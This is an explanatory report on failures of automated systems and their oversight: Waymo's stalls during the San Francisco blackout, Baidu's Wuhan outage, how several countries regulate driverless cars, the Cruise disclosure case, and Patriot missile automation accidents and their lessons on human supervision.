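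Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos spent some time in the area without power. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. That is an average of nearly two stops per car and a total of at least 53 hours standing still. The figure counts stops, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

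Waymo says that over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and that some were unrelated to dark signals. Even if dark signals had caused all of them, the fleet would have made only about one such stop for every four or five dark signals it crossed. A few minutes' delay can still do a lot of harm in heavy traffic. If one car leaves each lane of a dark junction every eight seconds, a car that stands there for two minutes holds up 15 others. At seven metres each, they fill 105 metres of road and may block the junction behind.

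The robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. For example, if an agent tells the third car in a row that it may go, it still can't move until the cars ahead do.

Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the number of dark signals. The power cut would certainly have caused serious congestion without any robotaxis, and police had to direct traffic by hand. The city does not claim to know how much of the gridlock Waymo caused. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 separate reports involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 concerned Waymos that blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was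 41 minutes late. The agency says its records omit many other cases because staff were too busy to write them down. But people are more likely to notice and report a stationary car during an outage, so the sevenfold increase is only a rough guide.

### Delays to ambulances and fire crews

The clearest harm was to emergency services. The city's 911 centre was already taking about 40% more calls than usual, and the fire department 58% more.

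City records list three occasions when a Waymo obstructed fire department crews. At the substation, firefighters had to move a car so more units could get through. The ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. arrived 40 minutes late. Staff first called Waymo about it at 5:28 p.m., and at 5:55 p.m. they were still asking when help would come. Near Grant Avenue, the first fire engine arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked a later unit. A dispatcher was still on hold about that car 21 minutes after the city first messaged Waymo to avoid the area.

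Dispatchers called Waymo's first responder hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company's executives directly.

Waymo had an earlier warning on 8 June 2025. According to the same records, dispatchers made five calls that day, totalling 38 minutes, without an effective response, and the company acted only after a text from the mayor. The hotline was the city's means of correcting the cars when remote assistance failed, but the same event overloaded both, much as the FAA's backup lines failed along with the main system in the November 2026 ground stop.

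Accounts differ slightly on who moved the stranded cars. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 and that first responders moved two. The city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars. Either number is small compared with 829 cars, but moving cars takes first responders away from emergency work.

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need to send fewer requests about dark signals. A sudden rise in such requests also triggers an alert inside the company. Both measures were in place by the end of January 2026. At the March hearing, Waymo managers said they had also trained more hotline staff and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. They would not say how many extra people they had hired for surges, or promise to feed the city's "avoid the area" messages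 directly into the cars' software.

The first measure addresses the cause that Waymo identified, but it removes a human check from junctions where the traffic is least predictable. At some of them, a police officer will be directing traffic by hand, and Waymo's November 2026 recall over police hand signals suggests the cars may not have been ready for this. One compromise would be to keep the check but limit the wait. For example, after 20 seconds without an answer, the car could take its turn if the junction was clear or pull over if it was not.

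California's new rules require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and allow local emergency officials to close an area to driverless cars electronically, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies must direct their fleets out of such an area within two minutes. These emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, but they carry out a 2024 state law, so they are not simply a reaction to the blackout.

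A 30-second rule would have applied directly to the 53-minute call. The two-minute rule might not have helped, because a car that is waiting for a remote answer or stuck behind another robotaxi may be unable to leave even if the company promptly directs it to.

San Francisco wanted more than this and asked the Public Utilities Commission to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult city agencies about them and test them in joint exercises. It also asked for the time, place and length of each stoppage. Waymo at first refused to reveal even the total, calling it confidential, but released it three weeks later. Without the details of each stoppage, the city cannot tell whether stalled cars tend to block the streets near fire stations or hospitals. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed ruling from a member of the commission, covers permits,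 airports and similar matters. None of its headings mention stoppages or emergency plans, though the proceeding remains open.

Three days after the new provisions took effect, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Fourth of July fireworks, and Waymos again contributed to gridlock. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor wrote to the state, citing reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed. He asked for working overrides and proof that fleets can handle large incidents. Waymo responded that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events.

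The company has since become quicker to stop service. During the blackout, it waited about six hours after the first signals failed. On 18 November, it paused its San Francisco operation after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, it paused again before a storm arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Stopping early keeps cars from getting stuck, but it works only for emergencies that can be forecast, which excludes earthquakes. It also leaves passengers without a ride when they may need one. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, told ABC7 that a city still has to get an emergency room technician to the hospital.

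### The stoppage in Wuhan

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of stationary robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer's figure of at least 100 vehicles. 凤凰网's later Chinese report, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a figure of about 80 to 100.

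Far fewer cars were involved than in San Francisco, but many had stopped on ring roads and elevated roads, where traffic is fast and passengers cannot easily walk away. The Chinese account describes several rear-end collisions involving drivers who could not avoid the stationary cars. Police reported no injuries. Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026).

In one passenger's account of the fallback, the car turned a corner and stopped, and its screen showed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. Ten minutes later nobody had come. The passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent who blamed a network fault, and got out. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) retells this account and notes that by September Baidu had still not published the cause or its repairs.

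The cars most likely stopped where they were because they lost contact with Baidu's computers. The Chinese account gives this as the cause, and Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication failure more likely. But police said only that there was a system failure, and without Baidu's own findings the explanation remains unconfirmed.

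If it is right, the two stoppages differ in an important way. In San Francisco, most of the stalled Waymos drove on by themselves, many probably once an agent answered, so the problem eased as the backlog shrank. In Wuhan, the cars apparently lost access at the same moment to something they all needed, and extra agents would not have helped because the cars could not reach them.

China's response was also much broader. Baidu stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan the next day. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that officials then suspended new permits for driverless cars nationwide, which also held back Baidu's rivals. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that permits resumed in July. Apollo Go returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan in August, after four months, whereas Waymo was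 back in most of San Francisco a day after the blackout.

A compulsory Chinese safety standard, which its drafters finished in June 2026, requires a car's onboard software to control the car sensibly when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. California's 30-second and two-minute rules make the company easier to reach and direct, but they do little for a car that the company cannot reach. The Chinese requirement is also fairly easy to test. An inspector could cut the connection to a car on a closed elevated road and see whether it leaves the traffic lane before it stops.

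## Who approves driverless cars and who can stop them

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was once a large rival to Waymo in San Francisco. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged an injured woman along a street, and the company left out the dragging when it described the crash to regulators. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, and the company never ran a driverless taxi service again.

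The case involved most of the US authorities that oversee driverless cars, and nearly all of them acted only after the crash. Britain, the EU and China require more approval beforehand, but Britain's system is not yet complete, and London's first robotaxis still have a driver at the wheel.

### What Cruise told each regulator

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, causing serious injuries (Michigan Public, 2024). Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over after a minor side impact clears the lane for other traffic, but in this case the woman was under the car.

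Cruise staff met regulators the next day and showed them video from the car. According to Fortune (2024), they intended to play all of it, but connection problems sometimes prevented this. They never mentioned the dragging, preferring to let the video "speak for itself". According to Luu's notes on the case, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it saw only the first part of the video and learned of the dragging from another agency.

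Much of this comes from an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach". Bryant Walker Smith points out for Stanford CIS that the firm also represented GM. Its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. Smith also notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report to the federal regulator, NHTSA.

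Four authorities took action, each with a different power.

| Authority | Power | Action against Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Permits to run driverless cars | Suspended them on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Permits to carry passengers | Suspended Cruise's driverless permit, then fined the company $112,500 in 2024 |
| NHTSA | Crash reports, investigations and recalls | Investigated, then imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 |
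| US Department of Justice | Criminal prosecution | Obtained a $500,000 fine over a false crash report in November 2024 |

Cruise acknowledges that the DMV's reasons included the failure to disclose the dragging. The company then stopped driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash. Its chief executive resigned. The penalties came to about $2.1 million, while GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage than the penalties, although GM mainly cited cost and competition when it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

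San Francisco had opposed the expansion of robotaxi services two months before the crash, but it issued none of the permits and could not suspend them. The overlap between state and federal authorities helped, because the DMV might otherwise have learned of the dragging much later.

### Federal law leaves approval to the maker

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet NHTSA's standards for parts such as brakes, lights and airbags. No federal official has to approve a model before it goes on sale, and no standard yet tests whether software can drive. A company can therefore fit an automated driving system to an ordinary car without federal permission.

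A car without a steering wheel or pedals is harder to certify, because some standards were written for cars with human drivers. Its maker needs an exemption, which normally covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reports that Amazon's Zoox in July received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car.

Officials want to remove some of these obstacles for everyone. In June the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only software will drive (Popa, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). NHTSA's head said he would "absolutely" consider doing the same for steering wheels (Claims Journal, *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels*, 2026).

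Removing a pedal requirement is reasonable if nobody on board will drive, but it doesn't address the bigger gap in requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. The administration is developing those requirements, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Until it finishes, federal officials depend largely on persuasion and recalls. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the department urged developers to find fixes for cars that get in the way of emergency crews.

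### Recalls and crash reports

NHTSA can open an investigation on very little evidence, as it did after a single media report of a Waymo passing a school bus. A company that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and correct it. If the company denies there is a defect, NHTSA must give the company a chance to respond before ordering a recall, and the company can challenge the order in court.

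This process works well for replacing a faulty part in a million privately owned cars. It works less well for a robotaxi fleet, where the urgent question is often whether to pause the service while engineers look for the cause. NHTSA does not license the service, so it cannot suspend a licence. In Austin, it could only ask Waymo whether it would stop operating during school hours.

The agency relies heavily on a 2021 order to notice defects early. The order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. In 2025, the agency loosened the order by extending the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. Companies also no longer have to report many Level 2 crashes in which nobody was hurt. School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026) notes that this could benefit Tesla, which accounted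 for more than 800 of 1,040 reported crashes in one year. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy defended the change as a way to improve efficiency and competitiveness.

Critics are right that the change makes faults harder to spot. A fault that steers a car into a barrier at low speed may injure nobody at first but may kill someone in a later crash. The old reports were also flawed because they didn't include mileage. NHTSA would learn more from a rule that required both mileage and crash reports than from either version of the order.

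### States, cities and the bills in Congress

State permits fill part of the gap. California requires permits from both the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission. Since July 2026, its police have also been able to issue the manufacturer a formal notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the manufacturer must pass that notice on to the DMV. Texas did not pass a law requiring state authorisation until 2025. School Bus Fleet, citing CBS News, reports that about half the states have laws on self-driving cars and that these laws vary. It also quotes an Austin fire captain on the city's safety group for driverless cars, who described local enforcement as "very limited".

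The proposed SELF DRIVE Act would override state laws on driverless cars and allow vehicles without manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of driverless cars and would require NHTSA to write a safety standard very different from its existing ones.

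A House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against it, but she still expected the parties to agree on a law eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

Companies have a fair argument for common rules, because a car that is safe in Nevada does not become dangerous when it crosses into Arizona. But the override could be a mistake if it covered state permits and gave no federal agency an equivalent power to take cars off the road. In 2023, a state permit let officials do this to Cruise's cars within weeks, while the federal penalty took almost a year.

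Driverless trucks have more support. In May, a House committee voted 62–2 for a transport bill that includes the first national framework for them. Holland & Knight (2026) wrote in June that it was still unclear whether either chamber would agree on broader legislation. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill to stop driverless cars from impeding emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Any of these bills that has not become law when the new Congress begins in early January 2027 will lapse.

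### Britain's careful and competent driver

In Britain, the first step in approving a driverless vehicle will be to decide whether it can drive itself. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires a vehicle to be able to travel "safely and legally" without anyone monitoring it in case they need to intervene immediately. A Level 2 system fails this test however well it drives, because it needs a supervisor. Ministers judge a vehicle by where and when it will be used, so they could authorise it for motorways but not for city centres.

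The Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", which is higher than that of the average driver. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is relative to the average driver, so it does not by itself show that the company's cars would meet the Act's standard.

The government published ten draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June. They include dealing with hazards before they become emergencies, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with emergency services. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard was too low for machines. Officials replied that nobody had defined a higher one, and that inventing one could delay cars that would prevent crashes.

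They also rejected a numerical target, mainly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet it. British roads have about five deaths per billion vehicle miles. A fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. A pilot fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 120 years to cover that distance.

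Examiners will judge the car's behaviour, much as they do in a driving test. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Examiners can assess a car this way before launch, but they will not discover a rare fault. A car could pass a hundred observed drives and still behave dangerously after a kind of collision that no examiner thought to stage.

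### Suspension on suspicion

Once ministers authorise a vehicle, a company becomes legally responsible for how it drives. Ministers can suspend the authorisation if they suspect a problem and intend to investigate, and the suspension can take effect as soon as they issue notice. A single traffic offence by the car is sufficient grounds for suspension, though ministers do not have to suspend a fleet over one. A company that refused to pause, as Waymo did in Austin, could not count on being allowed to continue.

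The Act also makes it a crime to give officials false safety information or to withhold information they have required. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the information would have revealed a heightened danger that later killed or seriously injured someone. Senior managers who consent to the offence are also guilty. If Cruise's omission had happened under this law, the longer sentence would not have applied, because the woman was hurt before the omission. It could have applied if a second car had dragged someone afterward.

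Ministers can also order a company to compensate road users who suffer loss or even "annoyance" because it breached its requirements. This power would be useful after a blackout like San Francisco's. Road users include people carrying out official duties on the road, so a delayed ambulance service might qualify.

Almost none of this applies yet. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) gives late 2027 as the date for the remaining provisions. Meanwhile, companies have been able to apply to run driverless pilots since 22 May 2026, according to *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026). An applicant must supply a safety case, and officials inspect its operations on site. Remote staff may only advise the car. The operator must report a serious occurrence within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 30 days. Pilot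 permits last about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026).

Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service on 3 September (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). They took an easier route by licensing the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so the law requires a licensed driver in the driver's seat, ready to intervene and legally responsible for the whole journey. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that no company in London had then completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process.

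### Approval by audit at the UN and in the EU

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the work on them took about ten years.

There are two texts because countries approve cars in two ways. The first text is for countries where an official body approves each type of vehicle before sale. These countries, which include Britain and the EU members, generally accept one another's approvals. British officials expected this text to take effect in early 2027. The second text also suits countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it would not bind anyone there until the US government wrote its own rule.

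According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the core requirement is that the maker must demonstrate that its system poses no unreasonable risk. A session record kept by GlobalAutoRegs confirms that the rules rely heavily on the safety case, the company's safety management and reports from cars in service.

For example, a maker might claim that its car stays put after hitting a person. It would support this with simulations, track tests and an analysis of what happens if a sensor is damaged. The auditor would check whether the simulations match reality and whether the company has a reliable process for finding hazards. A good auditor might also ask how the car detects whether someone is underneath it. But if neither the maker nor the auditor thought of that, the car would be approved with the same defect as Cruise's.

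The FIA, a federation of motoring organisations, is right to be cautious. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the UN rules a beginning rather than "definitive validation of this technology".

The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. These also rely on an audit of the maker's safety evidence and originally limited makers to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Member states still decide where such vehicles may operate. If an approved type proves dangerous, national authorities can restrict it or require a recall, and the European Commission can fine the maker up to €30,000 per vehicle.

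### China's permits

Chinese companies need permission from several levels of government. National ministries decide which vehicle models may enter the market. Cities permit road trials in stages, typically with a safety driver first, then without one, and finally with paying passengers. A city can therefore limit a new service to a few districts and expand it as the service's record improves.

China's national government can also stop the whole industry. After Baidu's robotaxis stalled in Wuhan, it suspended new permits for every company. This was a sensible precaution if rivals might have had the same weakness, but outsiders could not tell whether they did because Baidu had published no cause. In California, by contrast, the permit proceedings made a good deal of information public. According to a filing by Cruise, a judge ordered the company to attach the Quinn Emanuel report to its request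 to settle the case.

### How the EU AI Act divides the field

The EU's AI Act leaves most transport to older laws. Its detailed duties do not apply directly to cars or civil aviation, including air traffic management. Instead, when the Commission writes new rules under the vehicle and aviation laws, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account. The EU's aviation regulator has begun doing this in its proposal on AI.

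By contrast, the Act lists AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing road traffic. Suppliers of such systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

AI-timed traffic lights may not qualify as safety components under the Act. Its preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect people or property but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. Software that shortens queues does not clearly fit this description. The conflict monitor, which prevents conflicting green lights, fits it, but follows fixed rules and probably isn't AI. A supplier could argue that neither device is covered, although the Act also has a broader definition that includes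 components whose failure endangers people.

The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company supplies it. Because the exclusion depends on use, the Act could apply to a military drone's tracking software if a police force bought it. A product sold for both civilian and military use is covered from the start.

### What each system catches early and late

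| System | Likely to catch early | Likely to catch late |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | Non-compliant brakes, lights or other equipment | Bad driving decisions, until crashes or complaints reveal them |
| California permits | A company that lacks basic safeguards or misleads officials | Faults that appear only in a large fleet |
| British, EU and UN approval | Weak testing, poor safety management and known hazards | Hazards that neither the maker nor the auditor listed |
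| Chinese staged permits | Frequent faults in a small trial | Failures that depend on fleet size, as in Wuhan |

Approval rules everywhere are weak on fleet size. Waymo's cautious fallback would probably have worked well in a small pilot, even during a blackout like San Francisco's. So before regulators allow a fleet to grow, they could ask for a simulated blackout with the planned number of cars.

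Requiring an authority to review every important software change would involve another trade-off. Review might have caught the August 2025 release that led Waymo's cars to drive past school buses, but it could also have delayed the correction. A sensible rule would let a company restrict its cars or make them more cautious immediately, but require review before it gave them more freedom. The school bus correction shows that engineers cannot always tell which kind of change they are making, since a change that makes a car wait longer in one place may make it block traffic in another.

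Delaying approval can also lead to more injuries if the cars are safer than people. Waymo reports that its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If a fleet with the same advantage would have driven ten million miles in a year, a year's delay would mean about 30 more injury crashes. The figure would probably be lower in Britain, where roads are safer than in America. This argument is strong for a company with Waymo's record, but a company that has published no mileage has little evidence to support it.

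### Who pays for a crash

In the US, an injured person usually has to claim against the driver, the company or both, and show that someone was careless or that the product was defective. A robotaxi company is an obvious target because it runs the cars. According to press reports, Cruise settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million, several times what it paid in penalties. With Level 2 systems, the driver's duty to supervise makes a claim against the maker harder to win but doesn't always defeat it. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver had looked away from the road, and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

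In Britain, victims avoid most of this argument because the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* requires the insurer to pay if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. Browne Jacobson's *Automated vehicle insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* explains that the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the maker. The insurer also covers the person who handed over control, unless that person caused the accident by letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate.

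The 2024 Act will also protect that person from prosecution for how the car drives. The protection ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. It does not cover unpaid tolls, or tampering that lets the system run outside its authorised limits.

In the EU, the vehicle's insurer usually pays first after a crash, under rules that vary by country. A new product liability directive makes it easier to pass the cost to the maker. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and lets a court presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence. In China, who pays can depend on the city. Shenzhen's rules make the owner or operator of a driverless car pay first, but let them claim the money back from the maker if the car was defective.

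## Patriot missile batteries and the time to say no

The Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. It entered service in 1984, and 18 countries now operate it, according to *Patriot*, a profile of the system by the think tank CSIS. In one mode, it fires by itself unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Someone could have prevented each launch, but the crew that fired on the Tornado had only about a minute to question what the machine showed them, and they had been trained to trust it.

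### How a battery decides to fire

A battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. The radar sends out pulses and plots whatever reflects them. From a series of plots, the computer works out an object's height, speed and direction, then compares these with the typical flight of aircraft, cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The battery also sends a radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a code, but an aircraft that does not answer is not necessarily hostile, since its transponder may have failed.

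In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so an operator who does nothing permits the launch.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are more likely. Hawley calls its software "brittle" because it copes badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War crews had to stop Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for a person to manage each step, and by the end of the war the Army relied on automatic mode.

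### The clock error at Dhahran

In the same war, a Patriot battery failed in a way that no operator could have vetoed. On 25 February 1991, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The battery guarding the nearby air base never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, attributes the failure to the way the computer kept time.

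The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer converted the count to seconds to predict where a missile would be next. A tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form. The computer kept only 24 binary digits, which caused an error of about 0.000000095 seconds in every tenth. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, and the total error was about 0.34 seconds.

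After detecting a possible Scud, the radar searched for it again only within a small predicted area, the "range gate". The timing error moved this area away from the missile.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the shift was large enough for the system to lose a Scud, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The distances in the table imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but the audit elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 mph, or about 1,680 metres per second. At the lower speed the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far more than enough to lose the missile.

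On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. At that rate it would reach 50%, the point at which the system failed, after 20 hours, but Army officials did not work this out. They assumed nobody ran a battery that long, because its designers had expected it to move every few hours. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

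Restarting the system would have reset the clock in at most 90 seconds. Doing so every eight hours would have interrupted protection for at most four and a half minutes a day.

### A minute to recognise a Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

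The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The airmen therefore had no reason to follow the procedure for flying without a working one. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. They would have helped only if that part of the Tornado's transponder still worked. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

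The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also very broad, because its programmers had based it on missiles from around the world. A Tornado making a normal descent fitted this definition. The inquiry thought the definition should have covered only the threat from Iraq. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, cites evidence that testers had already found that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the problem or included it in operators' training.

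If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's path changed. But crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and practised against generic threats instead of learning to spot false alarms. US Central Command's investigation emphasised the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that they had, but listed those rules among the causes.

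Waiting a few seconds is easier than working out that a supposed missile is really a Tornado jet, but it is still a lot to ask of people who think the missile is about to hit them. By contrast, the remote agent who gave a Waymo the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin could have taken longer at almost no risk.

### The order that fired on an F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could be launched until someone made a launcher ready.

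In early April, radar interference created a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars close to one another could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its seeker to find the missile, found the F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

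The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley does not say how long this crew had, but he considers the recommendation unfair and doubts that the crew knew they had fired on an aircraft. His objection is persuasive because the new precaution had turned an order that sounded preparatory into an order to fire.

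Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it. Nobody was hurt.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, called Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriots were defending. The batteries engaged all nine and almost certainly destroyed at least eight. None of the missiles caused any damage.

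Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the two mistaken engagements amounted to one per 20,500 flights. That is a low rate, but real missiles were so rare that the two mistakes made up 18% of the 11 occasions on which Patriots fired. Nine of the ten supposed ballistic missiles were real, while the only supposed anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is little evidence of how accurate the anti-radiation label was in general, but Shukla (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* that nobody expected such missiles in the area, which was a good reason to doubt the label.

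The board found that the encrypted form of IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that air defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone", and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control and returning aircraft to have protected corridors.

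### Hawley on supervising a machine

In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence, Michael Vane, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, he also worried about their "unwarranted trust in automation". The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley, who had warned about this kind of failure in an unpublished 1992 paper.

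He begins by explaining that people are bad at watching a screen for hours when nothing happens, and that automation bias makes them even less likely to catch a mistake. Air defence operators who rarely make decisions also lose their skills and their sense of what is going on around them. When something unusual happens, they first have to catch up, which uses part of their minute.

Hawley therefore argues that automation often requires more expertise. An operator has to understand how the software arrived at a label to know when it might be wrong. After 1991 the Army instead gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. It judged them largely on set drills. A Patriot platoon leader quoted by Shukla said of the practice battles, "all it trains you to do is just react". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

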